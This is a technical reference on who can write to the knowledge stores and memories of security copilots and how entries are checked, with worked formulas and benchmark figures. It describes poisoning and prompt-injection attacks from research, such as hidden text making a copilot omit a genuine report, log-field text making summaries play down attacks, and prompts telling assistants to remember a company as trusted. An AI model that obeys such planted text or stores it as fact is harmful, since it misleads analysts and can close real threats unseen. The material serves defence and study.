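# Write access and integrity protection for the knowledge stores of security copilots

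## What security copilots store and why writing to it matters

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, accounts and networks for signs of attack. It works from alerts, which are notices that something looks suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country, an odd process on a server, or an email that an employee has reported as phishing. Many alerts are harmless, so the SOC has to triage them, which means deciding whether each one is a real threat or a false alarm.

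A security copilot is a language-model assistant or agent that helps with security work. Some copilots answer analysts' questions, and others triage alerts by themselves. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, an extension of its older Phishing Triage Agent, starts when a relevant alert arrives, gathers evidence and reaches a verdict. If it judges the alert malicious, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it marks the alert as a false positive and closes it. *What's new with Microsoft Perception at Ignite 2026* (Microsoft, 2026) reports that by November the agent could triage about 80% of the alerts in a typical queue of Microsoft Defender, the company's security suite.

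A general-purpose model lacks facts about a particular company, such as which training vendor it uses or which server runs unusual jobs at night. The copilot gets these facts from a knowledge store, meaning any persistent store that it reads from. One stored unit of knowledge is an entry. Elastic, which sells security software, reports that the share of correct AI verdicts in its own SOC rose from 60% to 92% with no change of model. It did this by giving the agents the investigation guide for each detection rule, risk data about users, and the reasons analysts had given for closing cases on the same rule in the previous 30 days. These are a vendor's figures about its own product. Still, if better text can improve verdicts that much, false text can presumably damage them, and anyone who can write to the store can change later verdicts without touching the model.

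This reference therefore covers two subjects. Write access is the ability to add, change or delete entries. Integrity protection means the measures that prevent improper changes, or at least make them visible.

### Three kinds of store

The most familiar kind is the document index, a searchable collection of texts that people mostly wrote for other people. Microsoft's *Describe knowledge base connections* lists what a customer might connect to Security Copilot: wikis, policy documents, investigation and response procedures, templates, historical data, libraries of database queries, and even material from public repositories. A customer can upload files or connect a search index, which the copilot then searches by keyword and by meaning. Much of this text predates the copilot, so the people who wrote or edited it were not considering how it might affect alert verdicts.

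Agent memory holds what an agent has noted down for its own later use. Dropzone AI's *Context Memory*, part of a commercial AI analyst, collects facts about an organisation that an experienced analyst would know but that do not appear directly in security data. According to Dropzone AI, the product automatically catalogues details such as user roles and typical access patterns, and each investigation adds to the knowledge base. Software often writes these entries, using whatever the investigation found.

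Feedback lessons are the smallest of the three stores and affect the verdict most directly. When an analyst disagrees with the agent and explains why in plain language, the agent derives a lesson that it applies to later alerts. A lesson is meant to change decisions, whereas a wiki page changes them only if the copilot happens to retrieve it.

### One lesson, from writing to verdict

In Microsoft's example, a company's human-resources department buys courses from an outside vendor, and a phishing agent keeps flagging the vendor's emails, which come from hrtools.com. An analyst tells the agent that mail from this domain comes from the training vendor and is not phishing "unless there's malware on the link endpoint". The agent stores this feedback in memory and applies it in later runs.

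In the current version of the agent, the analyst changes the alert's classification and types a reason. The agent turns the reason into a lesson, which the analyst can inspect before saving. An administrator can later reject the lesson. Microsoft says that when an alert matches the characteristics in the feedback, the agent uses the lesson as supporting evidence for its classification, but does not explain how this step works.

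A common way to build such a match is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches stored text relevant to a question and gives both to the model. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps, and the hrtools.com lesson would pass through them as follows.

1. An encoder, itself a small neural network, turns the lesson into an embedding. This is a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts on similar subjects lie close together. A vector database stores the embedding.
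2. Weeks later an employee reports an email from hrtools.com about a course that starts on Monday. The system makes an embedding of the new alert.
3. The retriever compares the alert *Q* with every stored text *T* by a score of the form Sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*)), where *f* and *g* are the encoders for questions and for stored texts. Sim is often the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers. The retriever keeps the *k* entries with the highest scores.
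4. The system puts those entries into the model's prompt beside the alert, and the model produces its answer from all of it.

The lesson is therefore weaker and less predictable than a filter rule that names a domain. The rule fires on every exact match and only on exact matches. The retriever picks up the lesson only if it scores well enough, and the agent then weighs it against its other evidence. For phishing, Microsoft lists that evidence as analysis of the message text, detonation of links and attachments (opening them in a safe environment to see what they do), screenshots, threat-intelligence feeds and searches across other security data. The documentation gives no figure for how much weight a lesson carries relative to these.

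### When the vendor's domain changes hands

Suppose the training vendor goes out of business, its registration of hrtools.com lapses and a criminal buys the name. The criminal can now send mail from the real hrtools.com domain, so it passes the usual checks for a forged sender address. The mail links to a fake copy of the company's login page that collects passwords.

The lesson was true when the analyst wrote it and nobody has altered it, but it now helps the criminal. The exception about malware offers little protection, because a page that asks for a password need not contain any malware. If detonation finds no malicious file, the agent has two reasons to call the email a false alarm: the clean result and the lesson about the sender. Other evidence may still outweigh them, since a screenshot of a copied login page is suspicious in itself. But if the agent reaches the wrong verdict, it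 closes the alert, and the analyst who might have spotted the mistake has no particular reason to look. The opposite error does less damage, because a harmless email marked as malicious stays open for a person to examine.

A lesson can also be wrong from the start because its author wrote it too broadly. If the analyst had written that mail from "our training vendors" is legitimate, without naming a domain, the lesson might match any message that presents itself as a course invitation, and an attacker would not need hrtools.com. Microsoft warns against such feedback. One of its examples of feedback that can fail is that an email is legitimate if its subject line has a positive tone, which any phisher can arrange.

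The third possibility is poisoning, in which an attacker places false or manipulative content in a store so that it affects later answers or actions. The attacker might add a second domain to the lesson, or get an analyst to accept a new lesson. The three cases look the same to the agent because in each one it retrieves a plausible sentence about a trusted sender.

Phishing triage also lets the attacker shape the query, whereas in many question-answering systems an attacker has to guess what users will ask. The attacker writes the email, the email triggers the alert, and the alert serves as the query. Anyone who knows or guesses what a lesson contains can word an email to match it.

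### Integrity, and why a stored falsehood lasts

Data loses confidentiality when the wrong people can read it, and integrity when it changes in ways it should not. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to RAG, where a confidentiality attack infers or extracts protected knowledge and an integrity attack pushes the system to produce, retrieve or act on content the attacker chose.

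Protecting a store's confidentiality does little for its integrity. If the SOC encrypts the hrtools.com lesson and restricts who can read it, outsiders will find it harder to learn which domain is worth buying, but a person with write permission can still change the domain. An attacker also doesn't need to read a store to corrupt it. The best-known early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, February 2024), assumed an attacker who could neither read the database nor query the model. After the attacker inserted five texts for each target question into a database of millions, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time.

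According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the method behind that figure works only when the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. This is a real obstacle for a fact that thousands of web pages repeat, but a much smaller one for a fact about a single training vendor, on which a SOC may hold one entry or none.

Research has since grown quickly but unevenly. Xu and colleagues selected 135 works published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 start by poisoning the stored knowledge. Of the 56 that mainly present defences, four start with the stored knowledge, and most of the rest act during retrieval, on the retrieved text, or on who can see what. These counts show a rough pattern because they depend on which works were selected and on giving each one a single main label, but the gap is wide enough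 that it would remain even if many works were relabelled.

Integrity can also suffer without an intruder. In *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) note that an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's stored notes sometimes stated the claim with more confidence than the user had, and agents relied on the claim less when the researchers edited the notes. Similarly, if an analyst writes that hrtools.com is "probably fine", a security copilot could store the lesson that it is fine.

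A manipulated prompt, such as an email with hidden instructions for the model, affects only the session that reads it, unless something from that session enters a store. A false entry in a store remains after the session ends. Lin and colleagues, several of whom work for a company that makes memory software, attribute the difference to three properties of long-term memory. Entries persist, so the agent can recall them in any number of later sessions. They also accumulate, so a cluster of slightly biased entries can shift an agent's behaviour before any one of them would trip a filter. Finally, they spread through shared stores and messages between agents to places their author never reached.

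The delay also makes detection harder. The conversation that produced the hrtools.com lesson may be months old by the time the lesson affects a verdict. A filter that inspects one exchange at a time checks the analyst's remark and the later use of the stored lesson separately, and each looks reasonable on its own.

### Hash, keyed hash and digital signature

Three cryptographic tools recur wherever people try to protect stored entries.

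A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a public function computes from a text of any length. Changing a single character of the hrtools.com lesson gives a different hash, so a SOC that kept the original hash somewhere safe can detect the edit. If the hash is stored beside the lesson, an intruder who changes the lesson can compute a new hash and replace the old one.

A keyed hash, usually the standard HMAC construction, mixes a secret key into the calculation, so an intruder without the key cannot produce a matching value for an altered lesson. But checking an HMAC requires the same key, so anyone who can check one can also forge one.

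A digital signature uses a private key to sign data and a public key to check the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key approved that exact data. Since the public key cannot be used to sign, the SOC can give it to every system that reads the store.

All three concern the stored bytes. If the analyst had signed the lesson when writing it, the signature would still be valid after the criminal bought the domain. A signature on a lesson that was too broad from the start would also be valid.

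### Where an attacker stands

Arzanipour and colleagues sort attackers by how much they can see of the model and how much they know about the stored data, which helps in judging how well an attacker can craft a text. For write access, the attacker's route into the store matters more, and four attacker positions cover most cases.

An outsider has no account in the organisation but can still send emails, publish web pages, register lapsed domains or edit public sources such as Wikipedia, which Zou and colleagues name as one way into a knowledge base. Lin and colleagues review an attack in which the attacker only manipulates a web page that an agent visits during its normal work, and the agent itself saves the content to memory.

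An ordinary employee has an account but no permission to teach the agent. This person, or someone who has stolen the account, may still be able to edit a wiki that feeds the document index, report emails as phishing, or query the copilot. Another attack in the same review uses only queries to plant lasting malicious records in an agent's memory.

The compromised authorised writer is someone whose job includes writing to the store and whose account or workstation an attacker now controls. The analyst who taught the agent about hrtools.com could be one. The attacker can submit a false lesson through the proper form with the proper permissions, and with a valid signature if they can also use the analyst's signing key.

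The store's operator controls the database or the machines it runs on. The operator may be a company administrator, a cloud provider's employee or an intruder with the same privileges. An operator can bypass the feedback form and change an entry, its embedding or a hash kept in the same database. If an HMAC key is also on that machine, the operator can recompute the HMAC. A signature gives more protection if its private key is kept elsewhere. The operator can still delete the signed lesson or restore an older signed version, but cannot produce a valid signature for new content.

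## Working out who can really write to a store

A database's permission settings list the accounts that may add, change or delete entries. Someone who edits a wiki page or sends an email needs no such account if a program later copies the text into the store. An effective writer is anyone whose content can reach the store, with or without permission to write to it directly. Effective writers can far outnumber the permitted accounts, so a SOC that reviews only permissions may miss most of them, including strangers.

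### Following the write path backwards

The write path is all the steps that store content and make it retrievable. A SOC can find the effective writers by tracing this path back from the store to the people at its start.

1. List the accounts that can write to the store directly. If the database accepts connections without a password, this means everyone who can reach it over the network.
2. List every source that feeds the store, such as uploaded files, wikis, ticket systems, websites and other indexes.
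3. For each source, list the people who can put content into it.
4. Follow every connector (a program that copies content from another system), crawler (a program that visits web pages and copies them), summariser and agent back to whatever it reads, and repeat steps 2 and 3 there.
5. Take the union of all the lists.

Step 4 matters most because a connector usually appears in the permission settings as a single service account. That account can represent everyone who writes to the system the connector copies from. Elastic's assistant, for example, can draw on existing search indexes and crawled web pages, each with its own writers.

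The procedure amounts to a recursive definition on a graph. Each node is a store, a source or a process, and an arrow runs from *u* to *v* if content from *u* can end up in *v*. Let *P*(*v*) be the people who can put content into *v* directly. For a process, *P*(*v*) also includes anyone who can change its code, prompt or settings, since they can change what it writes. The effective writers of *v* are then

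*W*(*v*) = *P*(*v*) ∪ ⋃ *W*(*u*), with the union taken over every *u* that has an arrow to *v*.

Such graphs often contain loops. For example, an agent may read an index and write its summaries back into it, so *W*(index) and *W*(agent) depend on each other. The definition therefore takes the smallest sets that satisfy the equation at every node. These can be computed by starting with *W*(*v*) = *P*(*v*) at every node and passing the sets along the arrows until none of them grows. A person is in *W*(*v*) exactly when they can write directly to *v* or to a node with a path to *v*.

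A filter between a source and the store removes that source's arrow from the map only if it blocks everything from the source. A filter that catches most malicious text makes an attack less likely to succeed, but the arrow stays because the source can still write to the store.

### A constructed example

At a hypothetical company, the security copilot searches an index that six administrators have permission to edit. The index also ingests a wiki that all 400 staff, including the administrators, can edit, a ticket queue that accepts email from outside, and the summaries that a triage agent writes after each alert. The agent reads from the same index while it works.

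| What feeds the index | Who can write to it | How their text arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Direct edits | 6 administrators | They change entries themselves |
| Wiki | 400 staff | A connector copies new and changed pages |
| Ticket queue | Staff, and anyone who can send an email | A connector copies the tickets |
| Alert summaries | Anyone who can trigger an alert | The agent repeats or paraphrases details of the alert |

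Six people are authorized to edit this index, but its effective writers include the 400 staff, everyone with an email account, and everyone who can set off an alert. The loop between the agent and the index adds nobody new.

The map also shows which changes would help. Taking index permissions away from five of the six administrators would stop them from editing or deleting other people's entries, but it would remove nobody from the union, because all five could still edit the wiki. If the company disconnected the ticket queue, outsiders could still write to the store through alert summaries. The company would have to close both routes to remove outsiders from the map, and the 400 staff would still be on it.

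Attackers can reach a store through alerts because they write many of the details in a log. This route is easy to overlook, since alerts seem to come from the company's own monitoring. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, assume an attacker who has no credentials or internal network access but can still choose the web address in a request, the browser name sent with it, the domain in a DNS query or the username in a failed login. Applications also typically log user input that causes an error, along with the error message (*LogJack*, 2026).

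Pandey and Bhujang planted manipulative text in such fields and had a model analyse the logs. The text affected summaries most. With the most effective kind of text and no defence, 96% of the summaries of malicious logs left out the attack, played it down or called the activity harmless when the log showed otherwise. Three simple defences, tried separately, reduced this to between 27% and 75%. The logs were synthetic and the model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current copilots, but an attacker would need the same access whatever the model. If the SOC indexes such a summary, a later investigation can retrieve the attacker's version of events as though a colleague had written it.

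### The confused deputy

Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged process that writes on behalf of someone without the privilege. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler on a shared computer at the company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler had permission to write there, but not whether the user did, and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

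A wiki connector has the same role as the compiler. The index checks the connector's account and accepts the text, whoever wrote it. But the connector is meant to copy what 400 employees write into the index, whereas overwriting the billing file was a misuse of the compiler. Making the connector act with each author's own permissions, a standard remedy for confused deputies, would shut out nearly everyone whose knowledge the company wanted to include.

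In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) restated the problem for RAG, with the copilot as the deputy. Their attacker is an employee who can save a document to the shared drive but cannot edit anyone else's. They tested Copilot for Microsoft 365 on documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. In their scenario, a manager writes a true sales report, a subordinate writes a false one, and a director asks the copilot about sales.

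The false report alone did not work, because the copilot presented both sets of claims and linked to both documents, which gave the director reason to be suspicious. When the false report also contained text addressed to the copilot, the copilot left out the genuine report. Other variants removed the citation or made the copilot refuse to answer on the subject. The subordinate never gained write permission on the manager's report, but could stop the copilot from telling the director about it. These tests are two years old and cover one product, which may well behave differently now.

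The same work describes how a false answer can spread through people. If the director pastes the copilot's answer into a new document, the index takes in that document too, under the director's name. A careful map of write access therefore needs to include the paths text takes through employees, because a wiki page that only staff can edit still contains outside text if staff copy emails into it.

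### How little access an attacker needs

Lin and colleagues group attacks on agent memory by the access each attack requires. They warn against comparing the success rates directly because each experiment counts success differently. Three levels of access correspond to different parts of the map.

PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison both assume that the attacker has corpus access, meaning the ability to place text in the stored collection. Lin and colleagues report that AgentPoison, an attack from 2024, succeeds at least 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned. In the constructed company, all 400 staff have corpus access through the wiki.

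*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that needs only query access. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks questions and reads the answers, and the agent keeps one memory for all its users. The attacker tries to make the agent confuse two subjects when somebody else asks, for instance by fetching one patient's prescription in place of another's. Across three agents, which handled medical records, web shopping and general questions, an average of 98.2% of injection attempts put a malicious record into memory. The agents then gave the attacker's reasoning in response to an average of 76.8% of later questions about the chosen subject.

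These agents began with four stored records or none, which favours the attacker. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but stayed above 80% on another set and in the shopping task. A store full of genuine entries may therefore make the attack less effective, but not reliably. The shopping agent saved only runs that had satisfied its user, which gives little protection when the attacker is the user.

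Every analyst who shares a copilot's memory has query access. An outsider who triggers alerts has partial access, because the alert serves as the query, but the outsider would not normally see the copilot's reply.

At the third level, the attacker has no contact with the agent and only needs it to visit a manipulated page. *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* (Zou, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, eTAMP, which plants a memory that takes effect during a later task on a different website. On simulated websites, the attack succeeded in up to 32.5% of cases with GPT-5-mini, 23.4% with GPT-5.2 and 19.5% with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. Success rose by as much as eight times when the agents were struggling with dropped clicks or garbled text. These are maximum rates, and the models are no longer the newest, but a security copilot that opens suspicious links and attachments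 will meet hostile content far more often than a shopping agent.

Later research also gives the attacker only this minimal access. The attacker in *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) can only publish material that the agent may read, and cannot query the agent or see its output. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark from November, alters only what a document, message or service returns to the agent, not the user's requests or the memory system.

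### Four channels into an agent's memory

A connector has a configuration page that a reviewer can inspect. An agent's decision to remember something is harder to map. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, a study from June, distinguish four channels through which agents write to long-term memory:

- The agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something.
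- A standing rule in its system prompt directs it to save whatever seems relevant, and it judges new material against that rule.
- It condenses its history into notes when its context fills up or the session ends.
- It turns a completed task into a reusable procedure.

In three of these channels, the model selects what to store without a request for any particular text, and it draws on a context that mixes the user's words with emails, web pages and tool output. It is safest to draw the map with an arrow from everything an agent reads to everything it can store.

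To measure the risk, Dash and colleagues built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack and seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and running code. The attacker had no direct access to the memory, the system prompt or the user's messages. After each task, the researchers checked whether the malicious instruction, or a paraphrase of it, had entered memory. In a separate session, they checked whether a stored instruction affected what the agent did. They tested two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running on GPT-OSS-120B.

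| | OpenClaw | HERMES |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that reached memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored instructions that later affected the agent | 17.40% | 64.70% |
| Plausible false facts that reached memory | 8.33% | 64.50% |

The second row counts only attacks that had already reached memory. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the products gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to the agents' design. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only if it runs a search. The same outsider is therefore a much more dangerous writer to HERMES's memory than to OpenClaw's, even though both agents use the same model.

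The third row is the closest to a false lesson about a training vendor, because such an entry contains no command and looks like ordinary knowledge. Such entries are also hard to detect. The best of four existing detectors for malicious prompts caught 84% of attacks with recognisable commands or patterns of repetition, but only 42.5% of those that resembled legitimate content.

The study has limits that matter for a SOC. It used one model, and neither agent is a security copilot. For email, chat and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the malicious text in a block labelled untrusted, which a real deployment might not do. They also left out memory shared between users, which MINJA depends on.

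A summariser can also add falsehoods that none of its sources contained. *Training the Knowledge Base through Evidence Distillation and Write-Back Enrichment* (2026) describes a system that condenses scattered documents into short notes and indexes them beside the originals. This improved results by 2.14% on average, but the model may invent details, which the system then writes back to the store and can later retrieve. A map of the people who can write to the store will not cover these details, because no person wrote them.

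### Companies planting preferences in assistants

Companies already try to write to the memory of other people's assistants. In February 2026 Microsoft described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning, in which a company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a pre-filled prompt that contains both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

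Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. All were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. Free tools, including a ready-made software package, generate the buttons.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft doesn't say how many memories changed. It reports that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier. The targets were general-purpose assistants. Even so, the finding points to a kind of writer that a permission review would miss. The visitor who clicks is the deputy, because the assistant receives the request as that user's own. An analyst who reads vendors' blogs all day could pass a vendor's preference into a team's shared memory without noticing.

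### Influence and drift

The map treats an administrator and a stranger with an email account alike, although the administrator can rewrite any entry and the stranger can only hope that the copilot retrieves a ticket. One way to rank sources comes from *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), which studies agents that search the web and write reports. It defines the recurrence of a page as the share of related questions for which the agent retrieves that page:

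recurrence(*u*) = (number of questions in *Q* that retrieve *u*) / (number of questions in *Q*).

A SOC could replay a month of past alerts and count how often each source supplied a retrieved entry. This recurrence count measures only reach. A page that the agent often retrieves may still rank too low to matter, or the agent may read it without using it, so the same work measures exposure, citation and mention separately. Past alerts also tend to understate the danger from an attacker, who can word a ticket to match the alert they are about to cause.

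The set of writers is also hard to determine because it changes, sometimes without any change to permissions. Suppose a crawler copies the training vendor's help pages from hrtools.com. If the domain lapses and a criminal buys it, the criminal becomes an effective writer that day. Adding a single connector can also extend the set of writers from the company's staff to the public.

Entries also remain in the store after their authors lose access. Lin and colleagues propose treating a write as authorised if a known source had permission under the policy in force at the time. Closing an account later doesn't remove what it wrote. Deleting a source document may not help at once either. In tests by RoyChowdhury and colleagues, the copilot kept using a deleted report for a time, with a link that no longer worked. Anyone who was an effective writer at any time since the store's oldest entry arrived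 could therefore have shaped its present contents. A SOC that dates its maps and keeps the old ones can look up who could have written an entry from the previous spring.

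## Checking an entry before it is admitted

Most companies cannot stop every outsider from getting text to the knowledge store, so bad text will sometimes reach it. The admission check takes place before an entry is added and has five steps.

1. Authenticate the caller, which means establishing which person or program is making the request.
2. Authorise the operation and its scope. A caller may have the right to add an entry but not to delete one, or to add one for a single team but not for everyone.
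3. Check that a person intended the write.
4. Screen the content for commands, secrets, contradictions and other warning signs.
5. Admit the entry, reject it or quarantine it. A quarantined entry stays on file, but the copilot cannot retrieve it until a person or a further check clears it.

### Permissions and intent

Authentication has to rely on credentials, because an attacker can write anything in the request. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) proposes SENTINEL, a five-layer filter that adds less than a millisecond to each write. One layer checks an entry's declared source but cannot detect a false declaration, so an attacker can name the agent as the source. Aegis, an open-source memory layer, lets callers give an entry a lower trust level than their own, but never a higher one (Karunanidhi, *Utility Under Attack*, 2026). A store can also refuse any entry that lacks a valid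 signature.

Create, update, delete and "apply to everyone" need separate permissions because each gives an intruder a different power. An intruder who controls an analyst's account with permission to create can add a lesson that hrtools-courses.com also belongs to the training vendor, but the genuine lesson stays in the store and may contradict it. With permission to update, the intruder can replace the domain in the genuine lesson. With permission to delete, the intruder can remove a lesson that a lookalike domain is malicious, and the content filter won't catch this because there is no new text to screen.

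A false lesson that is shared can affect every verdict in the SOC, rather than just one analyst's queue. The MINJA attack depended on one user's record reaching another user. Ordinary users could not make that happen if adding shared entries required a separate permission.

A request can pass both of these checks without being what the user wanted. For example, an assistant that obeys hidden instructions in an email still acts within the analyst's own session. Asking the assistant whether the analyst intended the request is no use, so the analyst has to confirm it outside the conversation, in a prompt that shows the exact text, operation and scope. *memorywire* (2026), a proposed common format for memory requests, has an approval option, off by default, that keeps entries out of every search until a person accepts them. Entries that an agent writes unprompted will fail this test simply because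 no person intended them, so quarantine suits them better than rejection.

### Quarantine with a deadline

Checks take time, and the store has to do something with the entry meanwhile. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, propose showing it for a limited period. Each entry carries one of four states:

- Provisional: the copilot can retrieve the entry although the checks have not finished.
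- Trusted: the entry has passed, and the copilot can retrieve it.
- Hidden: the deadline expired first, and searches no longer return the entry.
- Revoked: the operator or a later alert has withdrawn an entry that was once trusted.

Promotion is the authorised step that moves an entry from a less trusted class to a more trusted one. Here, an entry must pass separate checks on its source (credentials and provenance) and its content. A good result on one check cannot make up for failing the other, because an attacker may control a legitimate source.

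The clock starts when the entry first becomes visible. If no pass has arrived after the time *T*ₚ, a scheduler hides the entry. A late pass moves it straight from hidden to trusted, so no entry gets a second provisional period. Unchecked content therefore stays visible for at most

*E*ᵤ ≤ *T*ₚ + δ,

where δ is the time that searches take to stop returning an expired entry. The scheduler must not share a queue with the checks. In a simulated backlog, unchecked entries stayed visible for about one deadline when the scheduler was separate, and for about 50 when expiry had to wait behind the checks. The size of δ depends on the database. When the researchers enforced the rule inside the index of Milvus, a vector database, under its looser consistency settings, δ reached about 0.4 seconds, a large addition to a one-second deadline.

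The main experiment used 600 newsgroup posts, poisoned passages aimed at particular queries, and a backlog of checks. The median results with a one-second deadline were as follows.

| Policy | Poisoned results returned | Clean entries first visible |
|---|---|---|
| Admit at once, never check | 49 | At once |
| Check first, then show | 0 | After 6.3 seconds |
| Show at once, check without a deadline | 34 | At once |
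| Show at once, check with a deadline | 7 | Within 3 milliseconds |

The deadline also hid all six clean entries in each run, typically for 5.3 seconds. When the checks kept up, there were three poisoned results with or without the deadline, and checking first delayed clean entries by only 0.62 seconds.

These runs assumed that the checks eventually gave the right answer. Xu and colleagues also tested a real detector, which caught 125 of 128 poisoned items built with the method it was designed to detect, but only 4 of 64 built another way. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean items. Any poisoned item it promoted stayed visible, because the deadline applies only to provisional entries.

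Checking lessons before they are admitted looks like the better policy. A few seconds' delay may matter to a SOC in a live feed of malicious addresses, but a lesson about a training vendor can be delayed by an hour. In phishing triage, the attacker chooses when to send the email that serves as the query, so even a one-second window between admitting an entry and checking it is usable.

Other systems use "provisional" in the opposite sense. In *MemGuard* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a provisional record is one that the agent cannot normally retrieve. A model scores each finished task, and what the agent learned from it becomes active only if the score is at least 0.70 and the confidence at least 0.60. The scores stay with the record and influence later retrieval, which gave better results than using them only at admission. The experiments covered unreliable experience but did not include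 attackers.

### What write-time filters catch

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, July 2026) is the widest comparison of filters, a benchmark of 1,227 cases run on ten models. In each case, malicious text enters memory through a user's message, a tool's output or another agent, and a later task tests whether it changes the agent's behaviour. Direct attacks put the whole falsehood in one entry, while split attacks spread it over several plausible entries. Dormant attacks store something that takes effect only in a particular situation, such as a rule to copy an outside address on the month-end report.

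The table gives the share of later tasks on which the agent did what the attacker wanted, and its accuracy when nobody attacked.

| Defence | All attacks | Direct | Split | Dormant | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 94.4% |
| Reject text that a language model finds improbable | 58.6% | 50.5% | 45.2% | 68.8% | 61.3% |
| Rank less trusted sources lower at retrieval | 52.4% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
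| Reject unfamiliar words and addresses | 43.4% | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 94.0% |
| Reject contradictions of trusted entries | 20.1% | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 93.7% |
| Have a model judge each entry | 17.8% | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 93.8% |
| Combine source ranking with the unfamiliarity and contradiction filters | 10.7% | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 93.8% |

The attacker succeeded on 27% to 31% of tasks against six further defences, including prompt-injection detectors and tools that remove suspicious passages before saving the rest.

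The contradiction filter is simple enough to work through by hand. It compares a new entry with each trusted one and computes

*r* = min(1, 0.45*a* + 0.35*s* + 0.20*u*),

where *a* measures the overlap in wording, *s* indicates a mismatch in something like a domain or email address, and *u* indicates words such as "update" or "replace". It rejects the entry if the highest *r* exceeds 0.58. Suppose an attacker submits "Update: training mail now comes from hrtools-courses.com", and the overlap with the genuine lesson is 0.5. If *s* and *u* are both 1, *r* is 0.775 and the filter rejects the entry. If the attacker drops the word "update" and rephrases until the overlap is 0.4, *r* falls to 0.53 and the entry gets in. A real change of domain, announced in the first wording, would be rejected. And if the SOC has no earlier lesson about the vendor, the filter has nothing to compare.

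The last column of the table understates the harm done by refusing genuine new entries. The contradiction and unfamiliarity filters admit each case's clean background without checking it, because they need trusted entries to compare against. For defences with adjustable thresholds, Gao and colleagues aimed to keep 85% of clean entries in a calibration set, which would reject about 15 of every 100 genuine lessons. They also ran a control that rejects every new entry. It blocked all the attacks, but the agent was right only 2.2% of the time on tasks that depended on a legitimate update.

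Some filters are already available as software. *Agent Memory Guard*, a free Python package from the software security non-profit OWASP, screens reads and writes for prompt-injection phrases, leaked secrets and personal data, changes to protected fields, abnormal size and unusually rapid changes. A policy file sets the action for each finding: allow, redact, quarantine or block. The package also stores hashes of values that should never change, and takes snapshots so operators can restore an earlier state. In version 0.2.2, the example policy allows anything that no rule catches, and protection for vector stores is planned but not yet implemented.

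The project reports a recall of 92.5%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard*, the package caught 37 of 40 hand-picked attacks. It missed two access tokens slightly longer than the expected pattern and a large file just under the size limit. The attacks covered injection phrases, protected fields, leaked secrets and size, so the figure doesn't show how the package handles a plausible false fact. The package raised no false alarms on the 15 harmless samples, but a filter that wrongly flagged one harmless entry in ten would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of them.

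Roy and Basu (2026), in *MemSentry*, a framework from September, take their examples from security operations. In one, a message tells a SOC agent to remember that traffic from a certain address belongs to an approved exercise and to suppress its alerts. MemSentry accepts such a write, sends it to a person or quarantines it, according to a risk score:

*R* = 0.25(1 − *T*) + 0.30*S* + 0.20*A* + 0.15*D* + 0.10*C*.

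*T* is trust in the source, from 0 for an unverified outsider to 1 for a verified employee. *S* is the risk that a text classifier assigns, and *A* reflects how much of the affected system is outside the caller's authority. *D* is the projected damage to security, and *C* is the share of system components affected. MemSentry quarantines a write if *R* reaches 0.70 or if *T* is 0.

The framework detected 100% of the external attacks in its test, whichever of four classifiers it used. This follows from the second condition, which quarantines everything from an unverified outsider, including true facts, and would catch the same attacks without a classifier.

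For a verified employee, the first term is zero, and so is *D*, because the damage formula includes a factor of 1 − *T*. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.60, so MemSentry can never quarantine a write from a hijacked employee account. It can only send the write for review, and whether it does so depends heavily on the classifier. When the employee had access to every component, the best classifier sent 91% of the cases that needed review to a person, and the worst sent fewer than 3%. On ten pairs of nearly identical requests with different correct decisions, such as a new server rating with and without the owner's approval, no classifier got more than three pairs right. GPT-4 wrote the 1,000 main test scenarios, so real requests may be messier.

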